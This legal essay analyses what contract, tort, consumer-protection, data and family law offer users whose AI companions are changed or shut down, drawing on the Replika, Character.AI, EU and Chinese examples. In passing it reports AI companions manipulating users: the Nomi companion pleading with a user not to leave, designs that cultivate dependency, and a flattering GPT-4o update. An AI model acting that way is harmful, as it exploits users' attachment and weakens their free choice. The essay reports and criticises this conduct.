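Courts generally refuse damages for distress over a broken contract, even when the other party could foresee it. Broken contracts often upset people, and judges worry that such distress is hard to verify and to value in money. The Restatement makes an exception if the breach also causes bodily harm, or if serious emotional disturbance was a particularly likely result. Typical examples of the second are an undertaker who mishandles a body and a telegraph company that fails to deliver news of a death.

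English courts also compensate people for losing enjoyment they paid for. In *Jarvis v Swans Tours* (1973), a solicitor booked a skiing holiday in Switzerland for £63.45 because the brochure promised a lively house party. There were 13 guests in the first week, and he was the only one in the second. The Court of Appeal awarded him £125, about twice what he had paid. In *Farley v Skinner* (2001), the House of Lords held that pleasure or peace of mind need only be an important object of the contract, and upheld £10,000 for a man whose surveyor failed to warn him about aircraft noise.

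A companion subscription seems to fit these exceptions well. The provider sells comfort and company, and users surveyed by Harvard researchers expected to mourn their Replika more than a favourite app. A provider could hardly claim that distress was an unlikely result of taking the companion away. But Swans Tours broke its contract by not providing the house party it had promised. If a companion provider's terms let it change the companion, the change isn't a breach, so the user can't claim damages for distress on that basis.

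Companies could change this by making more definite promises. Knox and colleagues suggest, for example, that providers could agree by contract to release a companion's code when they stop supporting it. If a provider agreed to this and then closed without releasing the code, users could claim breach of contract, and a court might award damages for distress as well as the fee.

Tort claims, such as negligence, don't require a broken promise. But courts limit negligence claims for purely emotional harm, mostly to people who were in physical danger, who saw a close relative injured, or who had a special relationship with the defendant. In England, claimants generally also need a recognised psychiatric illness. Ordinary grief does not qualify, and on present evidence dependency on an AI companion would not either.

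American law also allows claims for the intentional or reckless infliction of severe distress, but only if the defendant's conduct was outrageous. An unpopular update would almost certainly not qualify. A company would be more likely to be liable if it knew particular users were suicidal and cut them off without warning, despite advice that this was dangerous.

Alfonzo argues that courts should recognise digital grief as a legal harm. On this view, a provider that erases a companion's memories subjects the user to "forced amnesia", and the user's grief is a foreseeable result of a design that deliberately created dependency. The argument is strongest where the provider intended that dependency, but courts have not treated foreseeability alone as enough for liability. An employer, for example, can usually dismiss someone if the contract and employment law allow it, even when the resulting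 misery is foreseeable. Alfonzo's proposal would therefore need a limit, such as holding providers liable only when they cultivated attachment and then carelessly withdrew the companion.

### Heirlooms and pets

Courts already have to decide how much a person's attachment to something without legal rights is worth. In *Mieske v. Bartell Drug Co.* (1979), a family took years of home movies to a shop for splicing, and the films were thrown away. The Washington Supreme Court upheld an award of $7,500 for the films' value to the family, but excluded purely sentimental value. It also refused to enforce a clause on the receipt that limited the shop's liability to the cost of blank film.

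In *Windeler v. Scheers Jewelers* (1970), a California court went further for a woman whose jeweller had lost her family rings. She had told the shop what the rings meant to her, and the court allowed damages for her mental distress. The provider of an AI companion also knows that its customers value their conversations, and may have designed the app to encourage this. If the provider carelessly deleted a customer's entire history, these cases would give the customer a reasonable argument by analogy. The argument would be harder to make if the customer could have downloaded the history but never did.

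Pets are closer to AI companions because their owners lose a relationship as well as an object. In *Corso v. Crawford Dog and Cat Hospital* (1979), a New York woman had arranged a funeral for her poodle and opened the casket to find a dead cat. The judge described a pet as somewhere between a person and a piece of property, and awarded her $700. A Tennessee statute allows up to $5,000 for the lost companionship of a dog or cat in some cases. Both rules compensate the owner rather than the animal, and neither requires anyone to decide whether the animal has rights.

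Most American courts have been less generous. Texas has let owners recover the sentimental value of destroyed heirlooms since 1963, and the Medlen family asked the state's Supreme Court to do the same for their dog Avery, whom a shelter worker had put down by mistake. In *Strickland v. Medlen* (2013) the court refused. It treated the claim as one for lost companionship, which Texas law reserves for a few close family relationships. Texans cannot recover for the loss of a best human friend through someone else's negligence, and the court did not want to treat dog owners better than people who had lost such a friend.

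This reasoning is a serious obstacle for companion users. A judge who would award nothing for the loss of a best friend's or a dog's companionship is unlikely to award anything for the loss of a chatbot's. A claim for the lost record of the relationship has a better chance, because a judge can compare the record to the family's films without ranking the companion against human beings.

Pet and heirloom owners also owned the thing that someone else destroyed, whereas companion users generally have only permission to use a service. Even owning the physical companion may not help. Knox and colleagues mention the mourning ceremonies that people in Japan held for Sony's AIBO robot dogs after repair services ended. The owners still had their robots, but owning them did not oblige Sony to keep repairing them.

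### Product liability

Manufacturers can be liable for injuries from defective products even if they never promised the injured person anything. In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, Gordon-Tapiero proposes applying this law to companions. A companion designed to maximise engagement and encourage dependence or addiction could have a design defect, and a company that knows its companion harms vulnerable users should at least have to warn them. Gordon-Tapiero thinks courts could develop standards case by case, which would push companies towards safer designs and let people keep the benefits of companions.

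Megan Garcia tried a similar approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, suing Character.AI's developer in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. She alleged that he had become intensely attached to a chatbot on the service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. According to Terms.Law, a filing on 7 January 2026 reported agreements to settle this case and four related ones. No jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the boy's death.

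Cases like this are about harm from using a companion, whereas a user who has lost one wants the product back. She could try to argue that the design was defective because it created dependence without a safe way to end it, and that the company should have warned her that the companion might change. But product liability normally requires physical injury or damage to other property. A suicide after a shutdown might meet that requirement if the family could prove causation, but grief and a wasted subscription would not.

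The threat of such lawsuits may even make disruptions more common, since a provider accused of making children dependent has a reason to end the relationships quickly. On 29 October 2025, while Garcia's case was pending, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit their daily chat time until then. A teenager who lost a companion that November would have had difficulty suing over both the harm of using it and the loss of it. To claim for the harm, his lawyers would have to argue that Character.AI should never have offered him the companion in that form. They could still object to how the company ended it, but they could hardly demand that the company restore it.

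## Consumer protection law

Contract claims usually fail because the provider wrote the contract and promised little in it. Consumer protection law gives people some rights that a contract cannot take away, and lets regulators act against companies that mislead or pressure their customers. The European Union has the most relevant rules because one of its laws directly covers companies that change a digital service while people are using it.

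### The Digital Content Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), which lawyers call the Digital Content Directive, required member states to write its rules into national law. Those rules took effect in January 2022. A San Francisco company that markets a companion app to people in Spain generally has to follow Spain's version.

The Directive covers digital services that people pay for. It also covers free services if the company uses people's personal data for anything beyond supplying the service or obeying the law, which matters because few companion users pay. For example, a free companion app that used conversations to target advertisements would be covered.

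A service must match its contract and have the qualities that are normal for services of its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect. The company's public statements, including advertising, help determine what is reasonable. The listed qualities include "continuity", but it appears beside functionality, accessibility and security, so it probably means that the service runs without interruption, not that a persona stays recognisable.

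The advertising rule may help users more. Replika's claim that its companion "remembers what matters to you" describes a feature, so a court could expect the app to have it. If a subscriber complains that the service fell short during her subscription, the company has to prove that it didn't. A disclaimer buried in the terms is no defence, because the company is excused only if she was told specifically about the shortcoming and separately accepted it.

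Companies still need to be able to change their services. Article 19, which appears in Better Regulation's *Article 19 Modification of the digital content or digital service* (2019), lets them go beyond what is necessary to keep a continuing service up to standard, on these conditions:

1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The change costs the user nothing extra.
3. The company informs the user clearly.
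4. If the change harms the user's access to the service or use of it in more than a minor way, the company says reasonably far in advance what will change and when, and explains the user's options. It must do so by email or in some other form that the user can keep.

A user who suffers more than minor harm from a change to the service can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. She loses this right if the company lets her keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that service still meets the required standard.

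### Applying Article 19 to Replika

Suppose a woman in Spain bought a year of Replika for €70 on 1 December 2022, and Luka removed erotic roleplay without warning on 3 February 2023. Article 19 applies to her because she made the contract after January 2022, but it would not cover someone who bought a lifetime subscription in 2020.

When Luka removed erotic roleplay, it took away a feature that the subscription had unlocked. This went beyond maintenance, such as closing a security hole, which keeps a service up to standard. Luka might have a defence if the law had required the removal, but the Italian order applied only to Italy.

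The contract also had to give a valid reason for the change. The Directive's preamble mentions adapting to new technology, coping with more users and "other important operational reasons". Safety standards, which Eugenia Kuyda gave as the reason, might qualify if the contract mentioned them. A clause that let Luka change anything whenever it liked would not be enough. Luka met the cost condition, since it charged nothing extra. A company that moved an existing feature behind a paywall, as Luka did with Replika in 2020, would probably fail it.

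Luka failed to give users notice, and they found out from their companions. So it may have broken the rule even if it had good reasons.

The woman's right to leave depends on how much the change harmed her use of the service. Under the preamble, courts should judge this objectively, based on the service's purpose and the features that are normal for its type. Losing sex from a romantic subscription is hardly minor. A change in manner is harder to judge. If Ada's dry jokes turned into earnest paragraphs, her user might feel that Ada had gone, but a court might decide that the app was still a good companion. The user would have a better argument if Ada became cold, because warmth is arguably a main feature of companion apps.

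If the woman in Spain left on 1 March, 275 days of her subscription would remain, and Luka would owe her:

$$70 \times \frac{275}{365} \approx 52.74$$

If the service had also been below standard since 3 February, she could claim about €5 for those 26 days, bringing her total to nearly €58. The Directive leaves compensation for grief to national law. A free user could also leave, as anyone can already do by deleting the app, but would get no money.

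Under Article 19, the company chooses whether to keep the old version available or let the woman end her contract and recover part of her fee. She wanted to stay with her companion, but she cannot insist on the old version.

She might do better under Article 14, which applies when a service falls short of the contract or of reasonable expectations. It entitles her to have the service fixed free of charge and within a reasonable time, unless this is impossible or disproportionately expensive. If Luka had advertised or agreed to provide erotic roleplay, she could ask the company to restore it. Luka would struggle to argue that this was impossible, because it restored the feature for longstanding users seven weeks later.

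Even if a court accepted this argument, the user would regain only a feature that the company had described, and only until the subscription ended. The argument would help little if the companion depended on a model that another company had retired.

Article 19 covers changes to a service and sets no notice period for closing one. When a provider closes halfway through a prepaid year, users can recover the unused part of the fee if the provider has any money left. Software that comes with a robot like Moxie generally falls under a separate directive on goods, which has no equivalent of Article 19.

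Member states cannot easily go further either, because Article 4 forbids national rules that are stricter than the Directive on matters it covers. If Spain required six months' notice before a provider changed a persona, companies would probably argue that the requirement was invalid. A stronger duty would have to come from the EU.

### Unfair terms

An older EU directive, from 1993, deals with standard terms that a consumer had no chance to negotiate. Such a term does not bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's disadvantage. An annex gives examples of terms that may be unfair, including terms that let a company:

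- change a product or service without a valid reason
- end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless it has serious grounds
- keep payments for services it has not yet supplied when it ends the contract at its own discretion
- prevent consumers from taking legal action, for instance by forcing them into certain kinds of arbitration

Several terms that American users have to accept could fail this test. One is Character.AI's right to end access "without prior notice", although a court would consider the whole contract before deciding. Consumer organisations can also challenge a term on behalf of everyone, so an individual user with €50 at stake does not have to bring the case.

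A successful challenge to a contract term removes that term. This can make a closure unlawful or force the company to give refunds, but it does not add a promise to keep anyone's companion available.

### The right to take one's data

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to data portability. They can obtain a copy of the personal data they have provided to a company, in a structured, machine-readable format, and take it to a competitor. The company must send the data directly to the competitor if this is technically feasible. It normally has a month to respond and can take two more months for complex requests.

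This right clearly covers what Ada's user typed about her sister's cancer, but it is less clear whether it covers the rest of the conversation. European regulators interpret "provided" to include data a company records while someone uses its service, but not conclusions the company draws from that data. The right might therefore not cover a stored note that the user "gets anxious before hospital visits". It also might not cover Ada's replies, because the company's software wrote them.

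The GDPR's separate right of access fills part of this gap. It entitles the woman to a copy of the personal data the company holds about her, including any conclusions it has drawn, though not necessarily in a format that another app can read. Neither right would normally give her the hidden instructions or the underlying model.

The right to portability also requires the company's legal basis for using the data to be either the user's consent or the performance of a contract. DIGILAW Clinique, a legal clinic at Sciences Po, and BEUC, a European consumer organisation, observe in a 2026 report that AI companies often rely on their "legitimate interests" instead. The right does not cover data processed on that basis.

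Under the Digital Content Directive, users who end a contract because of a harmful change also have a right to retrieve content that is not personal data, such as a description of an invented character. Together, these rules protect much of the record of a relationship, though another service may not be able to use it to recreate the persona. Users need to request the record before the company deletes it.

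### Misleading and aggressive selling

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs people's freedom to choose and is likely to change what they decide to buy. The Nomi companion begged a user not to go. An emotional plea like that might count as aggressive if the user is about to cancel, particularly if the company's software makes such pleas routinely.

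DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC think this directive protects companion users poorly. Its test is generally how a practice affects an average, reasonably informed consumer, and its drafters did not anticipate products whose whole design can influence people. They also examined the EU's AI Act, which bans AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting certain vulnerabilities. Age and disability count as vulnerabilities, but according to the Commission's guidelines, loneliness and grief do not. The ban may therefore not protect an adult who has just lost a companion.

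For six weeks, researchers from the clinic posed as vulnerable users of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. They found that Replika had strong safeguards but still encouraged dependency. Their main recommendations include protecting minors, recognising psychological harm and banning addictive features. None of these would require a provider to keep a companion available or to warn users before changing it.

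The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November and still a proposal, would replace the directive on unfair practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. For widespread infringements, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and another about children are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

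The proposal would also widen the definition of vulnerable consumers to include people whose judgement is impaired by a serious misfortune. Suppose Ada's provider made the companion colder and then offered a grieving user the old version for an extra €15 a month. Existing law treats exploiting a misfortune as a sign of an aggressive practice, but the new definition would make it easier to argue that grieving users need special protection.

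A duty to keep digital products working was under discussion before the Digital Fairness Act was proposed. EUObserver's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* listed practices that responses to the public consultation had suggested banning, including closing servers so that people could no longer play games they had bought, and funding AI companions through advertising that encourages addiction. The proposal's headline measures, however, are about how companies win and keep customers. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists manipulative design, addictive features, influencer marketing, gaming practices, subscriptions, personalised prices and AI agents that act for consumers.

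Critics want changes to the proposal. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises a digital rights group, thinks it leaves too much work to users. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope, coherence and whether it would protect people effectively.

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026 to protect children, could itself cause disruptions. Providers whose companions are accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The same rule would apply to general-purpose chatbots. A provider could comply by making its companions less affectionate, and a teenager who already had one might then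 lose it as Replika's users did.

### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 19. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair practices.

A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company intended to deceive. Kuyda's assurance in January 2023 that Replika's upgrade would take nothing away could meet this test if people bought or renewed subscriptions because of it.

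A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Replika's users could not have avoided the change because they did not know it was coming. Luka would argue that a safer app benefited consumers. The main difficulty is showing substantial injury. Small financial losses count if many people suffer them, but under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm is not ordinarily enough. The agency would therefore have a better case about fees for unused subscriptions than about users' grief.

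An older case suggests what the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could do about broken expectations. Orkin, a pest control company, sold termite guarantees that customers could renew for a fixed annual fee for as long as they owned their house. It then raised the fee for about 207,000 customers. In 1988, a federal appeals court agreed with the FTC that this was unfair, even though Orkin had not deceived anyone. An AI companion provider that sold lifetime subscriptions and later removed what made them worth buying might face a similar complaint, unless its terms clearly allowed the removal.

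In 2016, FTC staff investigated Nest's decision to disable Revolv, a hub for controlling household devices. They were concerned that customers would not have expected the company to disable a product they had bought. Staff closed the case without action, partly because Nest had sold few hubs and was offering refunds, which they accepted as a substitute for the product, as in the EU.

Users cannot sue under the FTC Act, but they can sue under many state consumer laws. The Supreme Court has also limited the FTC's ability to get refunds for consumers by going directly to court.

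In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm and protect children. Luka did not receive an order. The orders focused on the risks of using a companion, especially for children and teenagers, rather than on what happens when a provider takes one away.

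The California and New York companion laws both emphasize disclosure and user safety. California's law requires providers to disclose that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If a provider knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that the companion is an AI and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

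New York requires operators of AI companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that the companion is not human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither law addresses continuity, so a provider could delete every companion overnight without breaking either one. If a user became suicidal afterwards, the safety procedure could not apply because the companion would be gone. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* describes other states' laws as similar measures on disclosure and user safety.

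辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the New York and California laws with a draft of China's rules. According to 辛, the American laws let people decide what kind of relationship to have with an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. The Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable and is also meant to protect their other relationships.

### What China's rules require

China's rules apply to services that imitate human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Unlike the American laws, China's rules specifically mention the end of a service. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them in English, and the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

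Article 20 requires a provider to tell users before it stops providing such a service. If it cannot give advance notice, it must promptly publish an announcement. Article 16 requires the provider to let users copy and delete their chat histories. Article 10 makes the provider responsible for safety throughout the life of the service, including upgrades and termination, and requires it to be able to protect users' mental health. The article does not explicitly require planning for the distress a closure will cause, though one could argue that these duties include it.

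These duties are quite weak. As Yuan and colleagues point out, Article 20 sets no minimum notice period and no time for users to save their conversations afterwards. Article 16 does not require a format that another service can use. A provider could announce a closure on Monday, let users copy their chats one at a time, and close on Tuesday.

The rules protect users even less when a persona changes but the service continues. If new technology significantly alters a service, Article 22 requires the provider to carry out a safety assessment and submit it to the provincial regulator. The assessment must cover users in crisis, complaints and the protection of minors, among other topics, but it need not cover the effect on existing relationships. The rules do not require the provider to warn users about the change or offer them the old version.

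The rules also prohibit services from encouraging emotional dependence by excessively pleasing users, and from offering virtual partners or relatives to minors. A provider that discovers a major safety risk must take measures such as restricting functions or stopping the service. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can first issue a warning and order the provider to correct the problem. Fines for serious violations, or for refusing to comply, range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), and can reach 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has been harmed. Fines of this size would have little effect on a large technology company, but an order to suspend its service would matter more.

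### Does any law protect a persona?

One claim from September 2026 is that no regulation requires companies to preserve a persona or give proportionate notice of changes. The part about personas is true of these laws, since none of them entitles anyone to a particular companion, though European users may be able to demand that a company restore a feature it advertised.

In the EU, Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive requires a company to warn users reasonably far in advance of a change that does them more than minor harm. What counts as reasonable can depend on what is at stake, so the article in effect requires proportionate notice, though it is unclear how much weight a court would give to a user's attachment. China requires advance notice of a closure where possible but doesn't specify how long it must be. In the United States, the laws on AI companions require no notice, and the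 FTC can object to a sudden change only under its general powers.

A right to notice also does little for users if companies ignore it. Terms that let companies change general assistants without notice do not override Article 19 for consumers in the EU, but few users will know this, and someone owed €50 is unlikely to hire a lawyer to check.

### The case against more regulation

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, has urged policymakers to study the benefits and risks of AI companions further before restricting them. There are good reasons to be similarly cautious about continuity duties. Laws against deception already cover companies that lie about what they are selling. New duties would cost small providers more, relative to their income, than large ones, and some small providers might close, which the duties are supposed to prevent.

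Regulation also causes some disruptions, as it did for Replika's users in Italy. A rigid notice period could keep a harmful product in use. If the law had required OpenAI to wait a month before reversing the flattering GPT-4o update, users would have spent that month with a model the company knew was unsafe.

Legislators would also struggle to decide which relationships deserve protection. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) argues that researchers often claim people are attached to robots without adequate evidence. In developmental psychology, attachment involves seeking a particular individual for comfort in distress and relying on them as a secure base, not just liking them or spending time with them. A law that protected "attached" users would therefore need more than hours of use to identify them.

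These objections are much stronger against a duty to preserve companions than against a duty to warn people. A warning costs little, and a rule can make an exception for emergencies, as China's does. Providers would not have to measure anyone's attachment, because they can send the same email to every user. Such a duty would still be needed in the United States despite existing law, because a company there can avoid deceiving anyone by promising nothing.

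Companion apps and general assistants have continued to operate in the EU under Article 19, which is some evidence that companies can afford a duty to warn. The evidence is weak, though, because companies can ignore the rule and avoid the cost of complying.

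## What family law offers

Contract and consumer law treat a companion as something a person bought. Family law focuses on relationships and has long protected the weaker party when they go wrong or end. In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Clare Huntington of Columbia Law School argues that legislators should learn from family law when they regulate AI companions. She drafted the article in early 2025, and the Minnesota Law Review later published it.

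### Huntington's argument

Huntington counts a user's dealings with a companion as a relationship because the user experiences them as one. In her view, the user's attachment and the vulnerability that comes with it are real, even though being loved by the companion is an illusion. The law can therefore have a reason to act even if nothing can harm the companion.

Huntington bases her argument on attachment theory. The psychologist Harry Harlow raised baby monkeys with two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. The monkeys clung to the cloth mother for up to fifteen hours a day, even when the wire one supplied their milk. Later researchers, notably John Bowlby, argued that people form attachments at every age. Huntington expects users to attach to AI companions in much the same way, though Khan and Blagrove would want evidence of this for each kind of user.

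Harlow's monkeys were attached to a cloth mother that did not give them what they needed, and they later became abusive parents. People can also be deeply attached to something that is no good for them, which is why Huntington does not treat attachment alone as a reason to preserve a relationship.

She draws two state interests from family law, in encouraging good relationships and in reducing the harm from bad ones. Good relationships make people healthier, more likely to work and better able to govern themselves, while abuse harms its victims and the public. The state therefore has a reason to encourage companions if the evidence shows that they relieve loneliness, and to restrain them if it shows that they drive people away from each other. Her argument shows that the state may regulate companions, but not how favourable the rules should be.

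Huntington first recommends correcting the imbalance of power between providers and users. Providers design companions to encourage attachment, then use that attachment to get more of people's time and personal information. She follows the legal scholar Frances Olsen, who argued that when the state stays out of an unequal family relationship, it sides with whoever already has the power. For adults, she suggests fairly light measures, such as warning labels and messages that direct suicidal users to help, because family law lets adults make most of their own choices about relationships.

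Huntington would also require therapy bots to be licensed. People need qualifications to sell therapy, though not to comfort a depressed friend. She thinks companies that market chatbots as therapy should have to show that the product works and prevent it from having romantic or sexual exchanges with users.

Her proposals for minors are stricter and include age limits and designs that make a companion seem less human. She gives the example of a "possessive boyfriend" on Character.AI, whose jealousy and constant checking match the warning signs of domestic abuse. An adult might choose such a character, but regulators could keep it from children. She is more hesitant about banning emotional abuse by AI companions for adults. Only a minority of American states recognise emotional abuse between human partners in their laws, partly because it is hard to define and a ban may conflict with free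 speech.

Huntington admits that family law has a poor record in some respects. Child protection agencies have needlessly taken children from poor families and families of colour. She thinks this matters less here because the rules would constrain companies. Family law also largely ignores friendship, which is what many users want from a companion. She therefore borrows principles and analogies from family law, and does not propose that users should be able to sue under it.

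Huntington has been less consistent about what a companion is. In the draft, she wrote that from the user's perspective it is better understood as a person, and that the law should "arguably" treat it as one. In a later interview, Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, she resisted treating chatbots as people and said that users are really in a relationship with a technology company. The later view is more useful for protecting users because a company can owe them legal duties.

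### Does she address continuity?

Huntington describes the grief of Replika and Soulmate users, mainly to show how strongly people bond with companions. Her recommendations cover addiction, abuse and privacy, but not a duty to warn users about changes to a companion or to keep it available.

Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, an article about her work, lists questions that regulators might ask about a companion. The first is whether users can detach from it. This concerns a user's freedom to leave the provider rather than disruption, which happens when the provider stops serving the user.

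Some of Huntington's proposals would end relationships between people and their AI companions. In an interview, she called Character.AI's restriction of minors' access "a good move", although it took companions away from teenagers who were attached to them. Family law gives regulators a reason to be careful about how they end these relationships. As Huntington explains, the law lets the state remove a child from a parent only if the child faces an imminent risk of serious physical harm, because the bond matters even when the parent is a bad one. She doesn't apply this reasoning to companions. If regulators did, they could still end a harmful relationship, but they would have to count the break as a harm and try to soften it.

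In *The Impact of AI Companions on Family Law*, an essay in the Cardozo Law Review, Huntington (2026) asks whether leaving a young child with an AI companion for hours is neglect, how standards of elder care should change when robots provide some of it, and whether a therapy bot must report that a child has disclosed abuse. An example in her earlier draft shows why the last question matters. When the BBC tested two mental health chatbots in 2018, a tester wrote that they were 12 and being forced to have sex. One bot's reply expressed sympathy and then praised how much the tester cared about connection. In the essay, Huntington also asks whether poorer children will get AI teachers and therapists while richer ones keep human ones.

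One of the essay's questions is whether people could appoint an AI companion to make medical decisions for them. The answer depends partly on whether the companion stays the same over time, which is not among the essay's questions. Suppose a man with early dementia teaches a companion his wishes about life support, and the provider replaces the underlying model a year later. The new version might give his doctors a different answer, whereas a signed document would not change. Before giving a companion this role, the law would need some guarantee that it would stay the same, whether or not the user felt affection for it.

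### Support after separation

When a marriage ends, a court can order one spouse to support the other. Huntington gives one of the main reasons, which is that often one spouse earned money while the other looked after the family and lost earning power by doing so. The rule protects the financially weaker spouse by placing a duty on the other. It assumes two persons, each with needs and money of their own.

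Spousal support makes the end of a marriage less damaging, but it does not preserve the relationship. Every American state allows divorce without proof of fault, and no court will order a spouse to stay affectionate. Many support awards last only until the recipient can retrain or find work. For companion users, the nearest equivalent would be transition support for a limited period, perhaps longer for people who had used the companion for years.

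Ada has no income, so her provider would have to supply this help. But the provider's position differs from a former husband's. Ada's user may have paid a subscription and helped to improve the product through her conversations, but she did not give up a career for the company's benefit. The comparison supports practical help when the relationship ends, but gives little support for continuing payments and none for keeping Ada running forever.

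### Property claims between unmarried partners

*Marvin v. Marvin* (1976) began when Michelle Marvin separated from the actor Lee Marvin after seven years together. They had never married, and everything they acquired was in his name. She said they had agreed to share it, and that she had given up her career as a singer to be his companion and housekeeper.

The California Supreme Court held that unmarried partners can enforce such agreements, unless the agreement is for paid sex. If the partners never stated any terms, a court can infer an agreement from their conduct or award the reasonable value of one partner's services. The trial court found no agreement in Michelle Marvin's case but awarded her $104,000 to help her retrain. An appeal court overturned that award in 1981, leaving her with nothing. Illinois has rejected claims like hers, and Huntington notes that cohabitants' claims generally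 do worse than those of divorcing spouses.

The doctrine protects a person who contributed to a shared life based on an understanding about who would benefit. It places a duty on the partner who holds the property, and both partners must be capable of making an agreement. An AI companion can't make an agreement and owns no property to share.

The user and the provider can make an agreement, but the terms of service are an obstacle here too. A claim for the value of the user's work is a little more promising. If a woman spends two years writing a character and the provider earns money from it, she could argue, as Michelle Marvin did, that someone else is holding what she helped to create. The provider would reply that she accepted terms allowing it to use her work. Even if she won, she would probably get money or a copy of what she wrote, not continuity with her companion.

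### De facto parents

A de facto parent is someone who has raised a child without being its legal parent. In a 1995 Wisconsin case, *Holtzman v. Knott*, Sandra Holtzman had helped to bring up her partner's son, and the partner stopped her from seeing him after they separated. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to order visits in such cases if the adult proves four things:

1. The legal parent consented to the parent-like relationship and fostered it.
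2. The adult and the child lived in the same household.
3. The adult took on the obligations of a parent without expecting payment.
4. The relationship lasted long enough for the child to form a dependent, parental bond.

The adult must also show that the legal parent has substantially interfered with the relationship, and the visits must be in the child's best interests. Several other states have adopted this test or a similar one. But courts must still respect the wishes of fit parents. Huntington notes that in most states, a third party seeking contact must show by clear and convincing evidence that refusing it would create a substantial risk of serious harm to the child.

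Unlike support or a property award, this rule preserves a relationship. It protects the child's bond, along with the adult's interest in it, and places the duty on the legal parent, who controls access. The user can be compared to the child, the companion to the de facto parent, and the provider to the legal parent. The first condition fits surprisingly well, because a parent who encouraged a bond loses some freedom to end it, and Lange says much the same about providers.

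The third condition fits AI companions badly because it excludes paid carers. Parents can dismiss a nanny whom their child adores, and she can't use this rule to demand visits. The condition would also exclude AI companions, which companies supply for profit.

A visiting order also requires less of a parent than continuity would require of a provider. Holtzman was willing to see the boy, so his mother mainly had to stop blocking the visits. A provider would have to run the companion's model and pay for it as long as the order lasted. And judges make these orders because young children can't arrange their own relationships, whereas most companion users are adults.

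| Doctrine | Whose interest it protects | Who has the duty | Does it presuppose two persons? | What it suggests for companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support after separation | The financially weaker spouse | The other spouse | Yes, two spouses | Help for a limited period |
| *Marvin* claims | The partner who contributed to a shared life | The partner who holds the property | Yes, two people who can make an agreement | Return of what the user created |
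| De facto parenthood | The child, and the adult who helped to raise it | The legal parent | Yes, a child and an adult, with the legal parent as a third | Care in ending a bond that one has encouraged |

### The duty of a seller

Under all these rules, the person who owes the duty is or was a member of the family. An AI companion cannot owe a duty, so the only candidate is the provider, which sells the relationship but takes no part in it. The provider's duty therefore has to come from its conduct as a seller.

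The rules for paid professionals are therefore a better model than the rules for spouses. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists should plan for interruptions to their services. Before ending therapy, they should normally discuss the ending with the patient and suggest other therapists where appropriate. These duties don't require psychologists to love their patients, or prevent them from retiring. Huntington's licensing proposal concerns what a company must show before it sells a therapy bot, but a licence could also set conditions for withdrawing the bot. This would help only people who use products marketed as therapy, so someone like Vera, whose companion runs on a general assistant, would need a broader rule.

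### Laws against AI personhood and marriage

Legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI legal personhood, declare that it cannot be conscious or contain related provisions, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a survey of the bills. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. Tennessee's governor signed its law in April 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, 2026). Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) lists a further recommendation that it pass. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reported in June that the Nonhuman Rights Project was challenging Utah's law in court.

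The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from being spouses or domestic partners, or from holding any personal status "analogous to marriage", and would void any attempt to marry one. Missouri's H.B. 1462 would also deny AI marriage rights, according to Fox News.

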